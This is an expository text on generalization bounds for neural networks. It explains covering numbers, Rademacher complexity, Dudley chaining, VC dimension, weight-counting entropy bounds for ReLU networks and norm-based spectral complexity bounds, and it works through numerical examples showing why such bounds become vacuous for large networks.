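# Covering-number bounds for neural networks and the limits of linear and kernel theory

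## Covering numbers, Rademacher complexity and how they bound test error

Statistical learning theory studies when a model fitted to a finite set of examples will also predict well on new ones. Its central results are generalization bounds, which are upper limits on a model's error on new data. They are computed from the model's error on the training examples, the number of those examples, and a measure of how rich the class of candidate functions is. The two most important measures here are covering numbers and Rademacher complexity. They lead to sharp results for linear models and the kernel methods built on them, but for large neural networks they usually give an error limit above 100 percent, even though the networks predict well.

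A feedforward neural network alternates two operations: multiply by a matrix of adjustable weights, then apply a fixed nonlinear function σ to every coordinate. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$f(x) = A_L\,\sigma(A_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots \sigma(A_1 x)\cdots)).$$

A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The depth $L$ is the number of weight matrices, and the width $W$ is the largest number of coordinates (neurons) in any intermediate layer. Most networks also add a constant vector at each layer, which does not affect the arguments below. A network of depth 10 with 1,000 neurons in every intermediate layer has eight million weights in its eight middle matrices alone.

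Training chooses the weights using $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. In the simplest case, each label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the network predicts the sign of $f(x)$. The training error is the fraction of the $n$ examples the network gets wrong, and the test error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same distribution wrong. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. We can measure the training error, so an upper bound on the gap gives an upper bound on the test error. A bound of 1 or more is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

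### One classifier, then finitely many

If a classifier is chosen before anyone sees the data, each example is a coin flip that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the test error, and the training error is the average of $n$ such flips. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the training error falls more than $t$ below the test error is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the test error exceeds the training error by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 0.015.

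This argument fails for a trained classifier, because the learner picks it after seeing the examples used to measure its error. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that returns the stored label on every training input and 17 on everything else. Its training error is zero, but its test error is 1 if inputs never repeat.

The standard solution is uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. The guarantee therefore covers whichever function training selects from the class. Telgarsky calls this a brute-force approach because it may control far more than necessary. Many of the later difficulties with neural networks come from this approach.

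For a class of $k$ classifiers the proof takes one more line. The chance that at least one of them has a gap above $t$ is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so at most $k\,e^{-2nt^2}$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln k + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The limit depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as candidates are added. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.015 for a single candidate, 0.030 for a million and 0.040 for a trillion.

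### Covering an infinite class

A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so $\ln k$ is useless. But two networks with almost the same weights compute almost the same function, so a finite set of representatives may be enough to approximate the class. The approximation is measured by a distance between functions, such as the largest difference between their outputs on any input. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain the whole class. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) describes it as the number of representative predictors needed to approximate every member of the class to accuracy ε. The logarithm of the covering number is called the metric entropy.

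The 0-or-1 error, which counts mistakes, jumps when a score crosses zero, so two nearly equal functions can have very different error rates. The usual fix is to use the ramp loss, which depends on the margin $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The ramp loss is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. It is never smaller than the 0-or-1 error, so an upper bound on its expected value also bounds the test error. With γ = 1, changing the score by ε changes the loss by at most ε.

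Now take any $f$ in the class and swap it for the nearest ball centre. Its expected loss changes by at most ε, and so does its average loss on the training set. The centres form a finite class, to which the union bound applies. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $f$ in the class,

$$\text{gap in ramp loss} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} + 2\varepsilon.$$

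Kakade's *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers* and Petersen and Zech's *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025) prove bounds of this form, with constants that depend on the range and steepness of the loss. The radius ε can be chosen freely, but a small ε makes the approximation term 2ε small and the metric entropy large.

The linear functions $x \mapsto \langle w, x\rangle$ with $\|w\| \le 1$, on inputs with $\|x\| \le 1$, are a simple example. The functions with weight vectors $w$ and $v$ differ by at most $\|w - v\|$ on any input, so a cover of the unit ball of weight vectors also gives a cover of the functions. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius ε has $\varepsilon^d$ times the volume of the unit ball, so a cover needs at least $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ balls. To bound the number from above, suppose we place as many centres as possible in the unit ball at distances greater than ε from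 one another. Every point of the unit ball is then within ε of some centre, since otherwise we could add it as another centre, so the centres form a cover. The balls of radius ε/2 around them do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\varepsilon/2$, so there are at most $(1+2/\varepsilon)^d$ centres. The metric entropy therefore lies between $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and $d\ln(1+2/\varepsilon)$. According to *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), this growth, roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, is typical of smooth $d$-dimensional sets.

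With $d = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and δ = 0.01 the numbers are:

| ε | Metric entropy, at most | Square-root term | 2ε | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 304 | 0.124 | 0.200 | 0.324 |
| 0.01 | 530 | 0.164 | 0.020 | 0.184 |
| 0.001 | 760 | 0.196 | 0.002 | 0.198 |

Shrinking the radius ε of the balls by a factor of 100 multiplies the entropy by only 2.5, so the choice of ε has little effect once it is small. The ratio of $d$ to $n$ matters much more. With 100 examples instead of 10,000, the bound is above 1 for every ε.

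### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures richness in another way, by asking how well a class can match pure noise. Flip a fair coin for each training input to get random signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$, find the function in the class $F$ that agrees with them best, and average over the flips:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{f\in F} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i).$$

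Telgarsky checks the definition of Rademacher complexity on simple classes. A class with one function has complexity 0, since a fixed function has no correlation with coin flips on average. A class with only the constants +1 and −1 has complexity on the order of $1/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.008 for 10,000 examples.

If the loss takes values between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class satisfies

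$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{average training loss} + 2\,\mathrm{Rad} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where Rad is the complexity of the losses, seen as functions of the examples. The proof has a pretty trick in it. Imagine a second sample of $n$ examples and compare the training loss with the loss on that second sample, whose average is the expected loss. Pair the two samples up and, for each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap its members. Swapping changes nothing in distribution, because all the examples come from the same source, but it puts a random sign in front of every difference. Splitting the differences into their two halves leaves two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor 2. The last term pays for moving from an average to a statement that holds with high probability, and it stays small because changing a single example moves the largest gap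 by at most $1/n$.

For linear functions, let $\|w\| \le B$ and $\|x_i\| \le R$. The $w$ that best matches the signs points along $\sum_i \sigma_i x_i$, and it achieves $B$ times the length of that sum, divided by $n$. The expected squared length is $\sum_i \|x_i\|^2 \le nR^2$, because the cross terms between different examples average to zero. The expected length is therefore at most $R\sqrt n$, so Rad is at most $BR/\sqrt n$.

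This bound does not depend on the dimension $d$. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) extend it to classification and show that the test error is at most the average ramp loss on the training set plus $2BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ plus the same high-probability term. With $B = R = \gamma = 1$, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the two added terms total 0.069, compared with 0.184 from the covering argument, and the total would be the same with a million input dimensions. A narrower margin loosens the bound. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the first added term rises from 0.02 to 0.2.

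Kernel methods work because the bound does not depend on dimension. A kernel method is a linear model on features chosen before training. It maps each input $x$ to a feature vector $\phi(x)$ by a fixed rule and learns only the $w$ in $\langle w, \phi(x)\rangle$. The algorithm needs only the inner products of the features, $K(x,x') = \langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$, and the function $K$ is called the kernel. The feature vector can therefore be infinite-dimensional, as it is for the Gaussian kernel. Bandeira and colleagues show that the same bound holds, with $R^2$ now an upper limit on $K(x,x)$. Sharper results use an effective dimension, which counts the feature directions that matter at a given precision.

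### From covers to Rademacher complexity: Dudley's integral

The two measures are closely related. A finite set of $k$ functions whose root-mean-square size on the sample is at most $r$ has Rademacher complexity at most $r\sqrt{2\ln k/n}$, a fact called Massart's lemma. Take a class with values between −1 and 1, measure distance by the root-mean-square difference on the training inputs, and replace each function by its nearest centre. The replacement costs at most ε, so

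$$\mathrm{Rad} \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

This is wasteful, because it multiplies the full entropy of a fine cover by the full size of the functions. Richard Dudley's method, chaining, uses many covers at once, at radii 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Start at a coarse centre and walk to $f$ through the nearest centre at each finer radius. The number of possible steps grows as the covers get finer, but each step is short, at most three times the finer of the two radii it connects. Massart's lemma applied to the steps at each radius gives a short length times the square root of an entropy, and the sum over all radii is at most an integral:

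$$\mathrm{Rad} \le \inf_{\alpha>0}\left(4\alpha + 12\int_\alpha^{1/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon)}{n}}\,d\varepsilon\right).$$

Telgarsky proves this for classes that contain the zero function. Kakade's *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers* gives nearly the same statement, but with the integral extending to infinity.

Dudley's integral gives bounds with very large constants. For the linear ball with $d = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, it gives about 0.94, while the direct calculation gave 0.01. Its advantage is that the bound can shrink faster with $n$ than the bound from a single cover. When the metric entropy grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does in the norm-based covers for networks, a single cover gives a bound that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. The integral gives $n^{-1/2}$ up to a logarithm, so halving the bound takes roughly four times as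 much.

Dudley's integral bounds Rademacher complexity from above, and a result due to Sudakov uses covering numbers to bound it from below. Telgarsky concludes that Rademacher complexity and Dudley's integral agree up to logarithmic factors. If a class is too rich for one measure to give a useful bound on test error, switching to the other will not help.

### When a class can fit anything

Suppose that for each of the $2^n$ ways to assign signs to the training inputs, the class contains a function that equals the assigned sign at every input. Then for any random signs $\sigma_i$, some $f$ in the class has $\sigma_i f(x_i) = 1$ for every $i$. The supremum is always 1, so the Rademacher complexity is 1, the maximum for functions with values between −1 and 1.

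The error of a ±1 classifier on one example is $(1 - y f(x))/2$, so when the functions have Rademacher complexity 1, their errors have complexity ½. The bound uses twice this complexity, so it limits the test error to at most the training error plus 1 plus a positive term. This is uninformative because the test error of any classifier is at most 1.

*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* notes a corresponding lower bound: when the Rademacher complexity is large, the largest gap in the class is also large on average. Some functions in such a class fit the sample and fail elsewhere, as the classifier that answers 17 does. The bound is vacuous because it must hold for these functions too, not because its proof is loose.

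Large networks are close to this extreme, since training can make them fit even randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Counting the possible networks also gives an uninformative bound. If each weight is a 32-bit number, the network with eight million weights belongs to a finite class whose size has a natural logarithm of about 177 million, and the finite-class bound drops below 1 only after about 89 million examples. Yet practitioners train networks of that size on tens of thousands of images and get good predictions. Such networks are overparameterised: they have more parameters than training examples. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that worst-case counting becomes informative only once there are about as many examples as parameters.

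Petersen and Zech remark that some practical architectures are so large that the classical trade-off between fit and complexity suggests learning should be impossible. They correctly add that the theory gives only upper bounds, and a large upper bound does not prove that the error is large. The theory is therefore consistent with these architectures learning well, but it does not explain why they do. In July 2026, Bandeira and colleagues still listed why overparameterised models work among the field's open problems.

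A large parameter count cannot be the whole obstacle, because a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features and still has a good bound. The kernel's feature map $\phi$ is fixed, so the best match to random signs is the length of a single vector, and the calculation takes three lines. In a network, the features that feed the last matrix $A_L$ depend on $A_1,\dots,A_{L-1}$, so finding the best match also requires searching over every set of features those matrices can produce.

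## Proofs that count weights: why the covering number grows with width and depth

The simplest way to cover a class of networks is to ignore the features and lay a fine grid over the weights. Ou and Bölcskei (2024) do this with explicit constants in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*. They also prove that, for large networks, no cover gives a metric entropy bound of smaller order. To their knowledge, this is the first such lower bound.

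Their class contains every ReLU network with at most $L$ weight matrices and width at most $W$, where $W$ is at least the input dimension $d$. Every weight and every added constant lies between $-B$ and $B$, with $B \ge 1$, and inputs come from the cube $[0,1]^d$. For any ε below ½, the metric entropy of the class is at most

$$30\,W^2L\,\log_2\frac{(W+1)^L B^L}{\varepsilon}.$$

The logarithm has base 2, so the entropy is in bits. Multiplying by 0.69 converts it to the natural logarithms used in the previous section.

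### Rounding, error growth and counting

The proof begins by rounding every weight towards zero to a multiple of $2^{-b}$, which moves no weight by more than $2^{-b}$.

The next step bounds how far this can move the output. A neuron adds at most $W$ incoming numbers, each multiplied by a weight of size at most $B$, plus a constant of size at most $B$. Inputs are at most 1, so after $j$ layers the numbers inside the network can be as large as $((W+1)B)^j$. Because the ReLU never enlarges a difference, an error in the incoming numbers grows by a factor of at most $WB$ per layer.

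Now follow the rounding done in layer $j$. It acts on numbers as large as $((W+1)B)^{j-1}$, so it changes that layer's output by at most $(W+1)2^{-b}$ times as much. The remaining $L-j$ layers then multiply the change by at most $((W+1)B)^{L-j}$. The product is the same whichever layer we start from, and adding up the $L$ layers gives

$$\text{change in output} \le L(W+1)^L B^{L-1}\,2^{-b}.$$

To keep the change below ε, $b$ must be about $\log_2(L(W+1)^LB^{L-1}/\varepsilon)$. Each weight then has about $2B\cdot 2^b$ possible values, and the network has at most $L(W^2+W)$ weights. The entropy is therefore at most the number of weights times the bits needed to specify each one. The constant 30 is large enough to cover the factor $L$ inside the logarithm and the smaller architectures that the class also contains.

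Depth therefore increases the entropy in two ways. A deeper network has more weights to round, and each weight needs finer rounding because an error in an early layer passes through more multiplications. At a fixed ε the entropy grows like $W^2L^2\log W$, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples it and doubling the width increases it slightly more. The bound on the generalization gap contains the square root of the entropy, so it grows roughly in proportion to $WL$.

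Petersen and Zech prove a version that separates the two effects. For ReLU networks with $P$ weights, they bound the entropy, apart from rounding up, by $P\ln(P/\varepsilon) + PL\ln(2BW)$. The first term is close to the usual entropy of a $P$-dimensional set, like the $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for linear functions. The second term is the extra entropy that comes from multiplying matrices together.

### What the formula gives for a real size of network

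For $W = 1000$, $L = 10$, $B = 1$ and ε = 0.1, the factor $L(W+1)^LB^{L-1}$ is about $10^{31}$, so the proof rounds every weight to 107 binary places. Even with the constant 30 replaced by 1, the formula gives about $10^9$ bits, or 103 bits for each of ten million weights. The table shows the single-cover bound from the previous section evaluated at such values, with 60,000 training examples.

| Width | Depth | Bits per weight | Entropy in bits | Limit on the gap |
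|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 23 | 700,000 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 70 | 7 million | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 103 | 1.0 billion | 77 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 203 | 4.1 billion | 153 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 113 | 4.5 billion | 162 |

A cruder calculation, the square root of bits per example, gives about 130 for the middle row. Either way the bound is far above 1 and therefore vacuous, and restoring the constant 30 makes it more than five times larger. The middle row would need over 350 million examples to bring its bound below 1.

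Computers usually store each weight in 32 bits or fewer, far short of 107 binary places. Ou and Bölcskei also analyse such quantised networks. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the entropy is of order $W^2L$ times the smaller of that number and the logarithm in the main theorem. In our example, 32 is smaller than the logarithm, so depth affects the entropy only through the number of weights, as in the finite count of the previous section. The limit on the gap falls from 77 to about 43.

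Sparsity helps in the same modest way. If at most $s$ weights are nonzero, $s$ replaces $W^2L$ in front of the logarithm when $s$ is smaller. The bound has the same order even if the positions of the nonzero weights are not fixed in advance.

### Why a cleverer cover would not help much

Ou and Bölcskei show that no better proof could lower the rate at which this upper bound grows for networks with $W$ and $L$ of at least 60. They construct a great many networks whose functions are all more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. No ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can contain two of these functions, so a cover needs at least one ball per function.

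The functions are continuous and piecewise linear in a single variable, with evenly spaced corners. About half of the layers build the function. They can realise any choice of heights at a number of corners proportional to $W^2L$, provided that the heights are tiny. The other layers each magnify the result by a factor of order $WB$, so the final heights range over an interval whose length is exponential in $L$. The number of distinguishable functions is the number of distinguishable heights raised to the power of the number of corners. Its logarithm is therefore of order $W^2L\,(L\log(WB) + \log(1/\varepsilon))$, which matches the upper bound. Depth again enters twice, through the number of corners and through the magnification.

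The lower and upper bounds match only up to constants, which are one over 92 million and 30 respectively. For $W = 1000$, $L = 60$ and ε = 0.1, the theorem places the entropy between about 390 bits and a trillion. With 60,000 examples, an entropy of 390 bits would not make the generalization bound vacuous. Ou and Bölcskei say that they chose the constants for ease of exposition and that better ones are possible. The theorem shows how the entropy grows, but it does not show that the generalization bound must be vacuous for any network in use, and the ten-layer example lies outside its range. The evidence that practical networks are rich enough to make the bound vacuous comes from training them on random labels.

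An older way of counting, which uses only the signs of the outputs, gives the same growth as the lower bound. This matters for classification because a classifier needs only the sign, while half of the lower bound's growth with depth comes from functions with enormous outputs.

### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number $k$ of inputs for which the class can produce all $2^k$ labellings. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Peter Bartlett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the largest VC dimension among ReLU network classes with $P$ weights and $L$ layers lies between constant multiples of $PL\log(P/L)$ and $PL\log P$. A fully connected network of width $W$ has on the order of $W^2L$ weights, so both expressions grow like $W^2L^2\log W$ as long as the depth is at most polynomial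 in the width.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the upper bound comes from counting sign patterns. For $k$ fixed inputs, the network's outputs are polynomials in its $P$ weights as long as no neuron switches on or off for any of them. A collection of polynomials in $P$ variables can take only a limited number of sign combinations, and the logarithm of that number is of order $P$ times a logarithm. Each layer adds neurons that can switch on or off, and repeating the count over $L$ layers gives order $PL\log P$. Once $k$ exceeds this, the class cannot produce all $2^k$ labellings of the inputs.

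No limit $B$ on the weights appears here, because multiplying the last matrix by a million changes no sign. Covering numbers do require a limit, since without one the real-valued outputs can be arbitrarily far apart and the covering number is infinite. Clipping the output to the interval from −1 to 1 makes the covering number finite if the distance between functions is a root-mean-square difference, and Ou and Bölcskei then obtain an entropy of order at most $W^2L^2\log(WL)\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the distance is instead the largest difference on any input, the covering number remains infinite even with clipping, as *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) points out. With huge weights a network can jump from −1 to 1 almost at once, so two networks that jump at slightly different places still differ by nearly 2 somewhere in between.

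A large VC dimension matters in the worst case. Petersen and Zech quote the theorem that, for any learning algorithm and any class of VC dimension $k$, there is a data distribution for which the algorithm's test error exceeds the best in the class by more than $\sqrt{k/(320n)}$, with probability at least 1/64. The bound is meaningful only when $n$ is large enough to keep the square root below 1. The distribution is chosen to defeat the algorithm, and we can't determine from the VC dimension whether photographs or sentences behave like it.

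### Removing duplicate networks

Many weight settings compute the same function, so a grid of weights includes some functions many times. The $W$ neurons in a hidden layer can be reordered in $W!$ ways, and the network's output stays the same if each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights and its bias. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, keeps one ordering of each layer, for instance the one in which the biases decrease. In a network with one hidden layer, this shrinks the volume of weight settings to cover by a factor of $W!$. For deep networks, the resulting bound is smaller by a factor equal to the product of the factorials of the hidden-layer widths, and it holds for general activation functions.

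A factor of 1000! reduces the entropy only by its logarithm. For $W = 1000$ and $L = 10$, the nine hidden layers together reduce the entropy by about 77,000 bits out of a billion, less than one part in ten thousand. Shen also argues that the vanishing volume of distinct weight settings helps explain why wide networks are easy to train. That may be true, but the reduction barely changes the bound on test error.

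ReLU networks have a further symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor does not change the function the network computes. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses both rescaling and reordering. Each hidden neuron has one free factor, so fixing them all in our example removes 9,000 of about eight million dimensions, or roughly 0.1%.

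Removing symmetries can improve the constant, but for large networks it cannot change the order $W^2L\log((W+1)^LB^L/\varepsilon)$. Ou and Bölcskei's lower bound rules this out because it applies to the number of distinct functions, which already excludes duplicate weight settings.

### Regression, where counting weights works

The same bounds give excellent results when the statistician is free to choose the size of the network. In nonparametric regression the data are $y_i = g(x_i) + \text{noise}$, and the task is to estimate the function $g$, knowing only that it is smooth to some degree. Suppose that the class contains a network within ε of $g$, and that training finds the network with the smallest average squared error on the data. For networks and functions with bounded outputs, the expected squared distance between the fitted network and $g$ is then at most a constant times

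$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\ln N(\varepsilon^2) + 1}{n}.$$

Here the entropy is divided by $n$, without a square root. When a network is close to $g$, its squared error on each example is close to that of $g$, so the difference between their average errors fluctuates very little. For functions with smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives) in $d$ dimensions, Jiao and colleagues derive an error of order $n^{-2\beta/(4\beta+d)}$ with the square root and $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ without it, up to logarithms. When β and $d$ are both 1, the exponent improves from 2/5 to 2/3.

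Ou and Bölcskei consider functions on $[0,1]$ whose slope never exceeds 1. They fix the network's width and let its depth grow. A network of depth $L$ with weights no larger than 1 can approximate any such function to within order $1/L^2$, and the entropy of the class is of order $L^2$. The two terms are therefore about $1/L^4$ and $L^2/n$. They balance when $L$ is of order $n^{1/6}$, which gives an error of order $n^{-2/3}$. No estimator can improve on this worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

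The best earlier bound for deep networks had an additional factor of $(\log n)^6$. With natural logarithms and $n = 60{,}000$, this factor is about 1.8 million, while $n^{2/3}$ is about 1,500. With all other constants equal to 1, the earlier bound would fall below 1 only at about 25 trillion examples. Its proof used networks with arbitrarily large weights, so it had to rely on VC dimension. Ou and Bölcskei could use covering numbers because their approximating networks have all weights between −1 and 1.

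Entropy also limits how well networks can approximate functions. The functions with slope at most 1 have a metric entropy of order $1/\varepsilon$. If each lies within $\varepsilon$ of some network, then a cover of the networks, with slightly larger balls, also covers these functions, so the networks must have at least comparable entropy. Therefore, no network class of this size can achieve an error below order $1/(W^2L^2\log W)$, and Ou and Bölcskei's networks achieve this order. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* proves a similar result for smoother functions and shows that no other class with similar entropy, even one not made of networks, can approximate them better.

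The size of the weights matters less than their number, because $B$ appears inside the logarithm. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, use this to show that networks of depth 6 or 7 with smooth activation functions, such as the GELU common in language models, reach the optimal regression rate up to logarithms for any degree of smoothness by growing only in width. Their weights grow like a power of $1/\varepsilon$, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the entropy. Earlier constructions with a single hidden layer approximated smooth functions just as well but did not control the size of the weights, so they gave no guarantee about learning from data. ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot match these networks, because their depth limits how much smoothness they can exploit.

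All of these regression results choose the network to suit the data. In the fixed-depth theorem of Jiao and colleagues, the number of weights grows like $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ up to logarithms, which is always slower than $n$. But the well-known image classifiers that Petersen and Zech compare, trained on 1.2 million images, are all overparameterised, the largest by a factor of about a thousand. At that size, the entropy term is much larger than the other terms in the bound.

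The matching lower bound does not imply that such a classifier will do badly, because it concerns the class and not the network that training finds. The functions that make the entropy large are jagged lines with a separately chosen height at every corner, magnified by dozens of layers. Nothing in the proof suggests that gradient descent on photographs finds functions close to these. The same distinction between a class and its members applies to compression. The two bounds imply that no class whose number of weights is of smaller order can reproduce every network of width $W$ and depth $L$ exactly. Engineers nevertheless shrink particular trained networks by deleting weights, which is consistent with the theorem because it only concerns the hardest network in the class to compress. A bound for a particular trained network has to use some property of that network, and the most obvious candidate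 is the size of its weight matrices.

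## Proofs that use the size of the weights: products of norms across layers

Linear functions with weight vectors of length at most $B$ have Rademacher complexity at most $BR/\sqrt n$ on $n$ inputs of length at most $R$, regardless of the number of weights. Norm-based bounds try to extend this to networks by measuring the size of the weights instead of their number. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) shows that suitable norms alone can limit the complexity of an infinitely wide network. But the main bounds for deep networks multiply the norms of the layers, and the product grows exponentially with depth if the typical factor is even slightly above 1.

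### One hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of $W$ ReLU neurons,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{W} v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle u_j,x\rangle),$$

where $u_j$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is its outgoing weight. Suppose that the vector $v$ has length at most $B_2$ and every $u_j$ has length at most $B_1$. A direct calculation by Ma, Lin and Wang (2021), in *Machine Learning Theory*, gives a Rademacher complexity of at most $2B_1B_2R\sqrt{W/n}$. Quadrupling the width doubles this bound, although wider networks often predict better.

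The problem is that this calculation measures the two layers separately, so the bound changes when we rescale neurons in the way that leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. The sum

$$C=\sum_{j=1}^{W}|v_j|\,\|u_j\|$$

does not change under such rescaling. It is called the path norm, because it adds up the weights along the routes through the network. Ma and colleagues prove that the networks with path norm at most $C$ have Rademacher complexity at most $2CR/\sqrt n$, with no factor for the width.

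The proof rescales every neuron so that its incoming vector has length 1 and its outgoing weight becomes $v_j\|u_j\|$. The network's correlation with random signs is then a weighted sum of single-neuron correlations, with absolute weights that add up to at most $C$. This sum is at most $C$ times the largest absolute correlation of a single neuron. Putting all the weight on one neuron achieves this maximum, so the bound does not depend on the width. Allowing correlations of either sign adds a factor of 2. The ReLU never enlarges differences, so the bound does not decrease when it is removed. Removing it leaves the class of linear functions with unit weight vectors.

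The path norm is also linked to weight decay, a standard training penalty that adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Half the sum of the squares of two numbers is at least the product of the numbers, with equality when they are equal, so the smallest value of $\frac12\sum_j(v_j^2+\|u_j\|^2)$ over all rescalings is $C$. Ma and colleagues conclude that minimising either quantity, while requiring every training margin to be at least 1, gives the same functions. For these minimisers, the bound never gets worse as the network gets wider, because setting the extra weights to zero recovers the narrower network.

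A network trained from random weights may be far from this minimum, and then $C$ grows with the width. A common initialisation draws each weight from a Gaussian with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. Each $u_j$ then has length about 1.4, and $C$ is about $1.6\sqrt W$, or 160 for 10,000 neurons. With 60,000 examples, unit inputs and a margin of 1, the complexity term in the bound on test error is $4C/\sqrt n$, or about 2.6 at initialisation, which makes the bound vacuous because test error cannot exceed 1.

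### Covering the outputs layer by layer

For deep networks, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, combine two norms. The spectral norm $\|A\|_\sigma$ is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. The norm $\|A^\top\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the rows of $A$, that is, of the incoming weight vectors of the neurons in a layer. The spectral complexity of a ReLU network is

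$$S=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|A_i\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The $M_i$ are reference matrices chosen before seeing the data. They can be zero, the initial weights, or the identity for residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every margin $\gamma>0$ satisfy

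$$\text{test error}\le \widehat{R}_\gamma+\tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|\,S\ln W}{\gamma n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

$\widehat R_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, and $\|X\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths. Since $\|X\|\le R\sqrt n$, the main term is at most of order $RS\ln W/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and further logarithms.

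The proof begins by covering the possible outputs of a single layer on the training inputs. Suppose that the layer's matrix satisfies $\|A^\top\|_{2,1}\le a$. We can write its outputs as a weighted average of simple pieces, each of which carries one input coordinate to one neuron with a plus or minus sign. There are at most $2W^2$ such pieces. Now draw $k$ pieces at random, in proportion to their weights, and average them. The average is correct in expectation, and its expected squared error is at most $a^2\|X\|^2/k$. Some draw must do at least as well as the expectation, so $k=\lceil a^2\|X\|^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ pieces suffice for an error of ε, summed over the whole training set. There are at most $(2W^2)^k$ possible draws, and therefore

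$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le\left\lceil\frac{a^2\|X\|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2W^2).$$

The width appears only inside the logarithm because each element of the cover is a combination of a few pieces instead of a list of values for every weight. The sampling argument is due to Bernard Maurey.

The next step chains these covers together. For each centre in the cover of the first layer's outputs, we cover the outputs that the second layer can produce from it, and so on upwards. Layer $i$ multiplies the error it receives by at most $\|A_i\|_\sigma$ and adds the error $\varepsilon_i$ of its own cover. The sizes of the covers multiply, so their entropies add. Choosing the $\varepsilon_i$ to keep the total small produces the powers 2/3 and 3/2 in $S$. Suppose that the class sets an upper limit on each norm in $S$, and let $\bar S$ be the value of $S$ with these limits in place of the norms.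 Then

$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{\bar S^2\,\|X\|^2\ln(2W^2)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Dudley's integral converts the covering-number bound into a bound on Rademacher complexity. A union bound over a grid of possible norms and margins then makes the result hold for every network at once, so we can insert the norms of the trained network.

This bound does not have the leading factor $W^2L$ found in the covers that count weights, but the product of the norms, which is part of $\bar S$, is now squared and outside the logarithm.

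The margin has to be measured relative to this product. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound based on the raw margin would be invalid. Doubling every matrix in a ReLU network changes no prediction but multiplies the margin by $2^L$, so rescaling could make such a bound as small as we like. With $M_i=0$, this also multiplies $S$ by $2^L$, so $S/\gamma$ stays the same.

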